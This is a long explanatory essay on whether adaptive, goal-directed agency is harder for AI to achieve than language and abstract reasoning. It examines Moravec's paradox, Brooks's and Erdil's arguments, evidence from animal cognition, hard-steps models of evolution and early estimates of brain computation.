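# Is adaptive, goal-directed agency harder for AI than language and abstract reasoning?

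## The argument and where it came from

The evolutionary argument about artificial intelligence (AI) uses the order in which abilities evolved to predict the order in which engineers will reproduce them. Animals have sensed, moved and pursued food, mates and safety for hundreds of millions of years, while human language and abstract thought are very recent. Roboticists Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University and Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded in the 1980s that the older abilities are harder to build. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has since extended the reasoning from robots to software. If they are right, machines that carry out a long, untidy task on their own should arrive well after machines that talk fluently and prove theorems.

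Many AI forecasts depend on whether this argument is right. Suppose a model goes from failing a university mathematics exam to passing it within two years. A forecaster who treats intelligence as one general quantity will expect its successors to run an office or repair a boiler soon, but one who accepts the evolutionary argument will infer very little about those tasks from the exam and will want to see progress on them measured directly.

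Agency is the capacity to pursue goals over time by choosing actions, watching their results and changing course when circumstances change. A traveller exercises agency when her train doesn't come and she finds a bus, warns the friend waiting at the other end and still gets to dinner. Sensorimotor competence is skill at perceiving the physical world and moving a body in it, such as carrying a full cup of coffee across a crowded room. Abstract reasoning is drawing conclusions from symbols or general rules, as in mathematics, logic and chess. A shopper uses it to work out that 20 per cent off, followed by a further 10 per cent off, is 28 per cent off, not 30.

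Agency and sensorimotor competence evolved together in animals, but machines can have one without the other. For example, a program can rebook flights without having a body, and a welding arm on an assembly line can move very precisely without pursuing a goal. Evidence about robots therefore does not settle the question for software, or vice versa. The dispute is about the arrival of general-purpose agents, meaning systems that could take on an ordinary goal in unfamiliar circumstances and achieve it with little supervision.

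### Moravec, Minsky and Brooks

AI research began with abstract reasoning, partly for practical reasons. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) traces this choice to Alan Turing, who imagined a machine with cameras for eyes and microphones for ears in a paper written around 1948. Turing thought learning languages would depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. He recommended starting with games and codebreaking because they need little contact with the outside world.

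In *Uncommon Sense*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky of MIT recalled that one program could already handle difficult logic problems in 1956, and that another could do university calculus by 1961. Robots that could see and move well enough to stack children's blocks into simple towers did not appear until the 1970s. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, another section of the book, Minsky described how he, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students spent several years writing programs to move, see and grasp, along with hundreds of other small programs, before they had one such robot working. Afterwards they wondered whether even a thousand such "microskills" would enable a robot to fill a pail with sand.

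Minsky based his explanation on what people notice about their own minds: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." People are conscious of the clumsy processes that need watching, but not of the intricate ones that run smoothly. On this view, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it will be to program. If calculus feels exhausting and playing with a pail of sand feels trivial, the difference reflects human attention much more than the tasks themselves. Minsky's explanation does not depend on how old any ability is, so it could be true even if the evolutionary argument fails.

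Moravec came to the subject through a robot called the Stanford Cart. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) reports that the Cart crossed a cluttered room one metre at a time, and that the large computer controlling it processed the camera images for about fifteen minutes before each step. A crossing took about five hours, as long as the batteries lasted. Elsewhere, computers more powerful than those that had already managed chess, geometry and calculus could only "sometimes, with luck" find and pick up a block on a dark tabletop.

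Moravec first used evolution to argue about the route to intelligence, without addressing relative difficulty. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), he observed that good eyes and comparatively clever brains had appeared separately in several lines of mobile animals, including octopuses, but in no plant or stationary animal. Mobile creatures keep meeting new situations, so general methods are useful to them, while stationary creatures can get by on specialised ones. He concluded that building roving machines was a direct path to human-level AI.

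The best-known version of the claim about difficulty comes from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The general observation that many tasks hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold the results of a billion years of experience with the world, while deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that abstract thought seems difficult because people have not yet become good at it.

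People are poor at long calculations. William Shanks spent years computing pi by hand, and the 707 digits he had reached by 1873 were wrong from the 528th onward. In 1989 a computer passed a billion digits in a few months. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called people underachievers at longhand calculation and "veteran overachievers at perception and navigation".

The 1988 passage contains a second claim, which is easily confused with the one about age. Moravec held that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If so, a machine without that knowledge should reason badly as well as move badly. Language models are some evidence against this claim, since they have no bodies and learned to reason largely from text. This doesn't affect the claim about age, because walking could be harder than reasoning even if reasoning doesn't depend on it.

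Brooks made the argument at about the same time in *Intelligence without representation*, which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. He looked at how long each stage of evolution had lasted and inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can already move about in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He proposed to build that part first, in the form of autonomous machines he called Creatures, and set four requirements for them:

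- A Creature must cope appropriately, and in good time, with changes in its surroundings.
- It should be robust. Small changes in the world should make it perform a little worse and should not make its behaviour collapse.
- It should maintain several goals and switch between them as circumstances dictate, so that it can take advantage of good luck.
- It should do something in the world; it should have some purpose in being.

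An ordinary rat meets all four. A chess program of the 1980s arguably met none of them, and the mobile robots of the period did little better. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks described how those robots built a model of their surroundings, planned a path through it, and then followed that path. Most of the computing went into perception and model-building. The designers assumed they would deal with moving surroundings once they had mastered still ones, but no one ever extended any of those systems to do so.

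He also thought that the celebrated reasoning programs had skipped the difficult part. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a 2020 review of his paper, reproduces his example of a program that contains the statement that a person can sit on a chair. The researcher has already turned a cluttered room into the symbols for "person" and "chair", so the program only has to search. Critics thought Brooks was rejecting all internal representations. According to the review, he replied that he had rejected the traditional schemes and any explicit representation of goals inside the machine, but accepted partial models of the world. His Creatures were to have goals in the sense that an observer could see what they were pursuing.

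### From robots to software agents

None of Brooks's four requirements mentions a body, but he insisted on one as a separate principle, embodiment. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected in a 1993 reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, that operating systems and databases are also real, changing environments, and that a program could learn to act in them without wheels or cameras. So part of the old animal competence may matter for software too.

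Erdil took up this idea in a conversation with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI. It was probably recorded in spring 2025, since Erdil placed a November 2023 debate nearly a year and a half earlier. They agreed that people overrate the abilities that impress them. Higher mathematics impresses people because few can do it. Almost everyone can keep a simple errand on track, notice that a plan has stopped working and try something else, so almost no one considers this an achievement, though most jobs depend on it. Erdil added that these ordinary abilities are also likely to be harder to reproduce. He reasoned that if nearly everybody has an ability to about the same degree, natural selection has probably acted on it for a long time, which it has not done for chess skill, where people differ enormously. He counted agency, executive function, common sense and adapting plans among the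 abilities nearly everybody has, and granted that the rule has counterexamples.

Erdil and Barnett had both seen failures that fit the argument. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*. Its training text included many walkthroughs of the game, and Erdil expected that a human player stuck at the same spot could have asked Claude for directions and got a good answer. Barnett had tried to use Operator, OpenAI's tool for controlling a web browser, for routine tasks. It kept returning to the same content or stalled on a landing page, perhaps because the button it needed wasn't labelled "next". He too thought a language model would have given sensible advice if someone had described the page to it.

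Erdil did not attribute all of this to poor memory over long tasks, which Barnett considered the main obstacle. He cited small puzzles by Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models. In one puzzle, a directory holds numbered files, one of which contains a password. The model is told that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too, and that each command costs a dollar. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Models described as good at complex reasoning opened files at random until they found the password.

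These are observations of early-2025 models, and such examples go out of date quickly. The puzzle is also awkward for the argument because the models missed a two-line deduction, which is abstract reasoning by any definition. Erdil answered that the same model might well solve the problem if someone presented it as a puzzle, and that the difficulty lay in noticing mid-task that a deduction was available. That may be right, but it means the border between reasoning and agency is less sharp than an argument based on their separate ages implies.

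The step from robots to software does not follow automatically either. A few months earlier, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) had identified the old, heavily optimised abilities with perception and sensorimotor skill. He had expected AI to automate substantial parts of senior management early, although that job consists largely of planning and revising plans. An ability can also be ordinary without being old. Nearly every adult in a rich country can read a street sign, but writing has existed for only a few thousand years. It would take separate evidence to show whether everyday planning is more like reading or walking. Erdil said he would change his mind if models improved clearly and rapidly on a test of agency he could trust, especially if they could competently play Pokémon games for which they had no walkthrough.

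### The premises

Together, these versions give an argument with four premises. None of the three men set it out in quite this form, but each premise supports part of what they wrote.

1. The chronology premise: agency and sensorimotor competence took far longer to evolve than language and abstract reasoning. This is false if much of that time passed for reasons that had nothing to do with these abilities, or if language and reasoning run on machinery nearly as old as the rest.
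2. The difficulty premise: the time evolution spent on an ability reflects how hard the ability is. This is false if natural selection found a good design early and then merely kept it, or if an ability improved slowly because improvement brought little advantage.
3. The transfer premise: what was hard for natural selection is also hard for engineers. This is false if engineers have ways of working that natural selection lacked, such as studying a finished example or training a machine on recordings of people doing the task.
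4. The agency premise: general-purpose AI agents need the old animal competence, and not mainly the recent human one. This is false if a system that has learned from text to think a problem through can also act on its conclusions, notice when they fail and recover.

The conclusion is that capable general-purpose agents are harder to build than systems that talk and reason, and should come later.

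Moravec and Brooks rely on different readings of the second premise. Brooks emphasises how long the basic abilities took to appear, which suggests that a workable design is hard to find. Moravec emphasises how long natural selection went on improving them, which suggests that people now perform them extremely well and that a machine would have to do the same to match a person. If an ability is easy to achieve crudely but very hard to achieve at the human standard, Moravec would be right and Brooks wrong, and useful but clumsy machines could arrive early. Erdil follows Moravec. He does not think an ability's age is enough by itself, and speaks of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and for how long natural selection has favoured improvement in the ability.

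Brooks himself gave a reason for caution about the third premise. He warned in *Intelligence Without Reason* that evolution patches designs together from whatever worked before, and that the solutions animals have found for much of intelligence may be "terribly suboptimal". Engineers may therefore be able to leave out part of what took evolution so long.

The premises also all have to be true. Someone who gave each of the four an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole set about 41 per cent. But the effect of a false premise depends on which one it is. Without the agency premise, the argument could still apply to household robots but not to software. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument for it is bad, for instance because the internet is full of text but has far fewer records of people pursuing goals step by step.

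### Five meanings of "hard"

"Hard to build" can mean at least five things, and people who disagree about the conclusion often have different ones in mind.

A task may be hard because it needs a great deal of computing power. Moravec's group at Carnegie Mellon wanted an outdoor robot to drive at a few kilometres an hour, and Moravec estimated that this required processing about 100 times faster than the laboratory's mainframes. This kind of difficulty shrinks as chips improve, even without new ideas.

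A task may instead need data that are scarcer than text and expensive to collect. In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil pointed out that evolution had billions of years to optimise things in the real world, whereas engineers face tight limits on time and data.

Alternatively, agency may be hard because nobody has yet found the right algorithm, in which case more chips and data would help only slowly. Erdil leaned towards this view. He expected developers to overcome the obstacle by finding a new method and scaling it up, as they had with reasoning models (language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering). He did not expect a larger model of the existing kind to be enough. The evolutionary argument most directly supports this sense of "hard", since a long search by natural selection suggests a design that is difficult to find.

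Forecasters usually want to know how many calendar years a task will take to solve, which depends on much besides the task itself. Moravec recalled that in the 1970s, many would-be researchers stayed out of mobile robotics because it was so hard to keep a battery-powered vehicle with a camera and a video transmitter working. A deep problem that attracts enormous investment can be solved sooner than a shallow one that few people work on, which can stay unsolved for decades.

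The last meaning is reliability in use. A machine may manage a task once in a demonstration long before anyone can depend on it. The Stanford Cart's journeys typically consisted of about twenty moves, and each had to be accurate for the journey to succeed. If each move succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and cannot be corrected, only about 36 per cent of journeys succeed. At 99 per cent per move, 82 per cent succeed, and finishing nine journeys in ten requires about 99.5 per cent per move. If the machine can notice and correct a bad move, one error no longer ruins the journey. Noticing and correcting errors are part of agency as defined above, so a machine with weak agency will tend to look worse as tasks get longer.

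## What the evolutionary record shows

In *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks supported his case with a timeline of life on Earth. He dated the first single cells to roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish and other vertebrates to about 3 billion years after that. Mammals, primates and humans followed at shorter and shorter intervals, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. Researchers have since revised several of these dates, but the order of events remains the same.

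### How old the abilities are

Chemical traces in rocks suggest that life existed 3.7 billion years ago, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups first appear in the fossil record, began 539 million years ago. Nervous systems are harder to date because nerves rarely fossilise. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) report that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and already had an extremely primitive nervous system. They say only that nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so 600 million years is a rough estimate of their age. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, put the age of primates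 at 55 to 85 million years.

Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers have to infer the age of language. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on genetics. DNA studies suggest that the human population first divided into separate branches about 135,000 years ago. Every branch has language today, and all human languages share a basic design, so the capacity probably existed before the division and is at least that old. If Neanderthals could talk too, which researchers dispute, the capacity is several hundred thousand years older.

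| Event | Brooks's date | More recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.5 billion years ago | at least 3.7 billion |
| First nervous systems | none given | roughly 600 million, very uncertain |
| Vertebrates; Cambrian animals | 550 million | from 539 million |
| First primates | 120 million | 55 to 85 million |
| Humans | 2.5 million | about 2.8 million for the genus *Homo*, 300,000 for our species |
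| Language | none given | at least 135,000 |

Moravec's figures for the ages of sensorimotor skill and deliberate reasoning give a ratio of about 10,000 to 1. Dividing the time since the first cells by 135,000 years for language gives about 27,000 to 1. But for most of that time there were no animals. According to an article in Nautilus, single-celled creatures were the only life for about 3 billion years before sponges, which stay in place and filter their food, appear in the fossil record around 600 million years ago. Dividing the time since the first nervous systems by the same 135,000 years gives a ratio of about 4,400 to 1.

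The figure of 135,000 years for language is also too small. It measures how long people have certainly had language, but the premise is about how long language took to evolve. The changes to the brain and voice that made speech possible could have accumulated at any time since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. Comparing 600 million years with 6 million gives a ratio of 100 to 1.

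For forecasting AI, it seems fairer to start the history of agency with nerves than to start earlier. The earlier period was mostly taken up with chemistry, and as Shulman and Bostrom point out, nobody needs to reinvent a cell's energy supply to build a machine that runs on electricity. Some biologists would object to starting with nerves. Scientific American describes the work of Michael Levin and others in the field of basal cognition, who find learning, memory and problem-solving in cells outside any brain. A bacterium that swims towards food is pursuing a goal in a minimal sense, and its ancestors were doing so billions of years ago.

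How long an ability has existed is also different from how long it took to appear. By about 520 million years ago, animals with good eyes were swimming after prey. If nervous systems are about 600 million years old, basic animal agency took some 80 million years to evolve, only about 13 times as long as humans took after their split from chimpanzees. Evolution elaborated and improved it over the next 520 million years. Only the first 80 million years can support Brooks's point about finding a workable design, while all 600 million can support Moravec's point about refining it.

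### Reasoning in other animals

All these ratios are based on the assumption that abstract reasoning began with humans, but there is some evidence that part of it did not. In *Reasoning in the Chimpanzee*, Gillan, Premack and Woodruff (1981) tested Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens for words such as "same" and "different". She completed analogies between household objects, such as that a can opener is to a can as a key is to a lock.

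Honeybees can learn a simpler rule. In *The Concepts of "Sameness" and "Difference" in an Insect*, Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) had bees fly past a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and rewarded them for choosing the arm marked with the same thing. Bees trained on colours then chose correctly between new striped patterns. Bees trained on smells also applied the rule to colours, so they had not merely memorised particular sights.

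*Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, by Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015), reports an experiment in which hooded crows first learned to match identical items. The experimenters then showed them a card with two shapes. If the shapes matched, the correct choice was another card with two matching shapes, even though these didn't resemble the shapes on the first card. If the first card's shapes differed, the correct choice was another mismatched pair. The crows chose correctly more often than chance without any training on relations between pairs.

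Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008) made the opposing case in *Darwin's Mistake*. They accepted that many animals respond to relations they can perceive, but argued that only humans reinterpret these as instances of a more abstract relation, with roles that different things can fill. A person can see that an atom and a solar system share a structure although they look nothing alike. Much animal success on tests of sameness can be explained more simply by the animal noticing how much variety a display contains. Two matching shapes contain less variety than two different ones, so a crow could match one uniform pair with another without any concept of a relation. Sarah's analogies are harder to explain this way, but she was one animal with years of unusual training.

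Penn and colleagues are probably right that there is a large gap, since no other animal does algebra. But the gap lies within abstract reasoning, because applying a general rule to a new case counts as abstract reasoning by the definition used here, and bees apparently do it. Mills and colleagues quote a comparative study by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke which found "no higher cognitive abilities that are unique to humans in a strict sense", meaning abilities without precursors in other species. Humans may have inherited the beginnings of reasoning from earlier animals, in which case part of the supposedly recent ability is old, or crows and apes may have evolved those beginnings separately. Neither possibility supports the argument very much, though the chronology premise can still be true of language and of formal reasoning with symbols.

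### Why a long wait need not mean a hard problem

Even correct dates are weak evidence of difficulty unless evolution spent the time solving the problem. Much of that time was spent waiting for oxygen to build up, a delay engineers do not face. Mills and colleagues report that oxygen became a lasting part of the atmosphere only between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and settled near its present level 420 to 400 million years ago. Estimates of how much animals need vary, but are typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of today's level. People need more than half of today's level to live anywhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed.

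Low oxygen mostly explains the long period before animals, and that period drops out of the comparison if we count from the first nervous systems. Weak selection for intelligence also affected how long later developments took. Natural selection has no goal of producing intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom stress. Brains use a lot of energy, more intelligent animals often take longer to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die soon. Fish may lack abstract reasoning only because they would have little use for it.

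Sight and movement have been useful much more consistently, so they have the long history of strong selection that Moravec and Erdil describe. But part of that history was an arms race. When predators become faster, prey must become faster to survive at the same rate, and this can continue for hundreds of millions of years even if both sides had workable designs from the start. A long arms race is good evidence that today's animals are hard to match, but much weaker evidence that useful agency is hard to build at all.

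Years are also a crude measure because natural selection works over generations. At 25 years per generation, 6 million years is about 240,000 generations. A line of small animals breeding once a year would have had 600 million generations since the first nervous systems, 2,500 times as many. Population size widens the gap. Shulman and Bostrom give estimates of 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive today and fewer than 10 million humans before farming. So the human lineage produced language with very few trials by evolutionary standards, which supports Brooks's argument that the last stage was comparatively easy.

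Language was comparatively easy to evolve, however, for an animal that already had nearly everything else. A Spanish speaker may learn Portuguese in a few months after taking years to learn Spanish as a child, but that doesn't make Portuguese the simpler language. Human ancestors already had memory, fine control of movement, long childhoods and complicated social lives when they began to speak. Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein describe a similar accumulation much earlier in evolution. In work announced in Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, they identify five major changes in the computational capacity of brains, several of which could happen only after an earlier one.

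Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky of MIT have suggested that the last addition might have been small. Many vertebrates can process things in sequence. Human grammar also needs a way to handle phrases inside phrases, as in "the dog that the cat chased ran away", where a listener has to remember "the dog" while processing "the cat chased". Computer scientists do this with a push-down stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Berwick and Chomsky argued that a slight change to the wiring of a simple sequential processor is enough to add such a stack.

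In *A Slight Alteration* (2019), an exchange of letters in *Inference*, the research analyst Philip Pilkington objected that Berwick and Chomsky's circuit diagram required about 40 specific changes, roughly ten in each of four boxes, and that a single misplaced connection would break the circuit. He also noted that engineers had electrical circuits by 1800, while the earliest simple push-down stack he could find dated from 1959. Berwick and Chomsky replied that the diagram only illustrated that a modest rewiring can have a large effect, and that nerves can grow in more directed ways than random rewiring of silicon. They agreed that how the human capacity arose is still unknown. Their suggestion therefore gives a reason why language could have come quickly once animals had the rest, but it doesn't show that language did arise this way.

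### Counting independent origins

Biologists also judge how hard a trait is to evolve by counting how many times it has evolved. If an ability has evolved repeatedly in unrelated lineages, it cannot depend on one extraordinary accident. Mills and colleagues note that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which led the biologist Ernst Mayr to call their evolution "not at all improbable".

By this measure, the ranking is reversed. Octopuses see well, move deftly, remember, use tools and explore, although the ancestor they share with humans was a tiny worm-like creature. The ancestors of crows and humans diverged about 300 million years ago, yet a captive crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago according to Shulman and Bostrom, use tools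 and have some sense of number. *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2024), which examines how 35 traits are distributed across the animal kingdom, also treats complex brains and cognition as having arisen in different lineages. As far as anyone knows, only the human lineage has produced full language.

If evolution produced agile, perceptive, goal-directed animals several times but language only once, language looks like the harder step. There are three reasons not to put too much weight on this inference.

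The animal lineages inherited nerves and many genes from common ancestors. All known eyes, for example, use light-sensitive proteins called opsins. Even sponges, which have no nervous system, carry a large set of the genes that other animals use to build one. The first nervous systems might have needed great luck to evolve, and everything after them might have been easy by comparison. Shulman and Bostrom think it somewhat plausible that early neurons were this hard to evolve. They also mention a subtler possibility, that some early nervous systems happened to have a design that scales up well and others did not.

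A trait that appears to have evolved only once may also have evolved several times. The first lineage to fill a niche may keep all others out. Humans have spread across the planet and may have driven other human species, including Neanderthals, to extinction. If so, language could be fairly easy to evolve and still have only one surviving line of speakers. Very old innovations may likewise have had rivals that failed or went extinct without leaving a trace.

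Finally, the kind of intelligence that octopuses and crows have might not lead to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare these animals with chess programs, which beat people at chess by methods that are of little use elsewhere. This caveat matters more for their question, which was whether evolution shows that human-level AI is feasible, because a crow is only a partial step towards that. Brooks's claim is about abilities that a crow already has, since it would easily pass his four tests for a Creature.

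### Selection effects and hard steps

The evolutionary record has a bias that better fossils could not remove, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study their history. Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with biological sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, Earth would probably have none, so its presence is evidence that it is not extremely hard. The presence of intelligence is not similar evidence, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, every observer would live on a planet where it had.

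This observation selection effect applies to language, if observers need language, and to everything language depended on, probably including the first nervous systems. It does not apply to octopus intelligence, because people would exist to study evolution whether or not any mollusc had become intelligent. Convergent evolution of this kind is therefore unusually valuable evidence.

Researchers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. One of them finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly selected from all the people created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so she should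 be about 99 per cent sure of heads. On the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before she sees her room number, that favours tails by 100 to 1, which exactly cancels the evidence from her room number and leaves her at even odds.

Under the self-sampling assumption, if only intelligent observers are counted, the existence of humans is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve on a planet. The self-indication assumption strongly favours theories on which intelligence evolves often, almost regardless of the fossil record. Many philosophers dislike drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Self-indication also cannot rank agency against language, because it makes the whole path to humans look easier without showing which part was hardest.

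The timing of events is more informative, though still limited as evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear was comparable to the total time Earth would stay habitable. He assumed that total was some 10 billion years; estimates are now nearer 5.5 billion, which brings the two times closer together. If intelligence typically evolved quickly, it should have appeared when Earth was young. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved in time. On this account, the delay comes from a few "hard steps", evolutionary transitions that would each be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable.

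In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what such a history would look like and illustrated it with locks. Suppose someone has to open five locks in order by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, the time each lock took would reveal which was which. But if everyone who tries has only an hour, and we hear only about those who succeed, the three hardest locks will typically each have taken about a quarter or a third of an hour. A lock with an average time of a million years would look the same, because the rare person who opened it within the hour must have done so quickly.

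If *n* hard steps all happen, in order, within a habitable period of length *T*, their average spacing can be calculated. A hard step has nearly the same tiny chance of happening in every year it is possible. Making it ten times harder divides that chance by ten in every year, so the spread of dates stays the same among planets where the step did happen. The *n* dates therefore behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 stretches, which are the wait for each step and the time left at the end. No stretch tends to be longer than another, so each is *T*/(*n* + 1) long on average.

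The first stretch is longer than some duration *d* only if all *n* points land beyond *d*. Each does so with probability 1 − *d*/*T*, so together they do with probability (1 − *d*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By symmetry this holds for every stretch. The chance that a given hard step took less than *d* is therefore

1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Hanson inferred a limit on the number of hard steps from how much time remains. If 1.1 billion of 5.5 billion years remain and there are seven hard steps, the chance of finishing at least this early is (1 − 0.2)<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent. Many more steps would make humanity's timing hard to explain.

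If there were five hard steps in 5 billion years, each would take about 830 million years on average. The chance that a particular step took less than the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split is 1 − (1 − 0.0012)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. The number of steps makes little difference, since the chance is 0.4 per cent with three steps and 0.8 per cent with seven.

The model implies that a step was probably not hard if it followed very soon after its prerequisites were in place. A step that took a long time may have been hard, but the length of the wait doesn't show how hard. If nervous systems took 900 million years once their prerequisites existed and another hard step took 300 million, the other step could still be a million times less likely than nervous systems. Brooks's inference assumes that more time always means more difficulty, but in the model this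 doesn't hold among hard steps.

### Were there any hard steps?

The model might be wrong. Mills and colleagues examined five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, roughly as the model predicts. But they argue that each candidate could have been likely once conditions allowed it. Oxygen explains several of the delays. Competition from the first arrivals, or the extinction of rivals, could explain why each seems to have happened only once. They offer this as an alternative to test, not as a refutation of the model.

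Their table of earlier proposals fits poorly with Brooks's argument. All eight published lists of hard steps in the table include the appearance of humans or of human intelligence. Only one includes animal intelligence, and only one includes an early form of the eye. However, physicists and planetary scientists drew up many of these lists, partly by looking for things that happened once, so the lists don't independently measure difficulty.

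Hanson (2025) was not persuaded. In his blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, he granted that any one transition might have had to wait for the right conditions, but thought it would be a remarkable coincidence for the waits to be similar in length to each other and to the time remaining. He distinguished hard searches, which he calls "try-try" steps, from "delay" steps, which take a roughly fixed time, and "enabling" steps, which require a change in the environment. Only the try-try steps bear on how difficult a design is to find.

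Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two accounts. Photosynthesis was perhaps a hard step, but the oxygen it produced took around half a billion years to build up, and complex cells took a billion years or more to transform the planet. If these delays total 1.5 billion years and humans arrived four fifths of the way through the habitable period, the best estimate of the number of hard steps, counting humans as one, falls from four to between two and three. That leaves 4.2 billion years for the hard steps. With three steps in that time, the chance that a given step took under 6 million years is still only 0.4 per cent, so short waits remain unlikely even when the delays are included.

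Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to disasters that can undo a step. If a lineage risks losing what it has gained during a long wait, the lineages that succeed will tend to be those that moved on quickly, so a short wait is weaker evidence that the next step was easy. Shulman and Bostrom had considered the same complication and expected its effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

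### When did the wait for language begin?

The figure of 0.6 per cent depends heavily on the choice of 6 million years, the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. That split is a convenient starting point because chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, but the formula requires the time since everything language needed was in place. If apes had been ready for language for 10 million years before the split, those years should count too. The table shows the chance that a hard step would take no longer than the wait for language, again assuming five hard steps in 5 billion years.

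| Language became possible with | Length of wait | Chance for a hard step |
|---|---|---|
| the split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.6% |
| early great apes | 16 million | 1.6% |
| the first primates | 70 million | 7% |
| the last ancestor shared with crows | 300 million | 27% |
| the first nervous systems | 600 million | 47% |

A short wait is evidence that a step was easy, and we can estimate how strong that evidence is by comparing these percentages with those for an easy step that takes 6 million years on average. The easy step has a 63 per cent chance of happening within 6 million years, which is about 100 times the chance for a hard step. Within 70 million years, the easy step is about 9 times as likely to happen as the hard one, and within 600 million years the two are close to equally likely.

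Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in the human line since its split from chimpanzees. Two in such quick succession would be very unlikely, but a single hard step could have occurred after the split if most of the wait for it came before. Watson thinks something like this happened. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the human combination of traits as an unlikely step. A 500-million-year wait would not be unusual for a hard step, with a chance of 41 per cent.

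The right starting point for measuring the wait for language depends on what language needs. Early fish surely lacked too much of it, so 500 million years seems too long. It is harder to name something that every elephant, crow and ape lacked for the past several million years and that appeared only in human ancestors. Proposed candidates include a large brain relative to body size, free hands, an unusually cooperative way of life and fine control of the voice. If language needed one of these and human ancestors acquired it late, the wait was short, and Brooks was right that the last stage was easy for a creature that already had it. But if several lineages had the ingredients for tens of millions of years and only one began to speak, the evolutionary record gives no good reason to think that language was the easier problem.

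## What brains, genomes and human differences show

Even if evolution needed a long, difficult search to produce agency and sensorimotor competence, engineers would face the same difficulty only if they had to repeat that search or something like it. The transfer premise assumes that they must. Researchers have tested this assumption by estimating how much computing a brain does, how much of its design fits into a genome, and how much computing it would take to rerun evolution.

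### How much computing a brain does

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood fairly well what it computes, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes roughly ten images a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. To match a retina, a computer would therefore need

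1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.

Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

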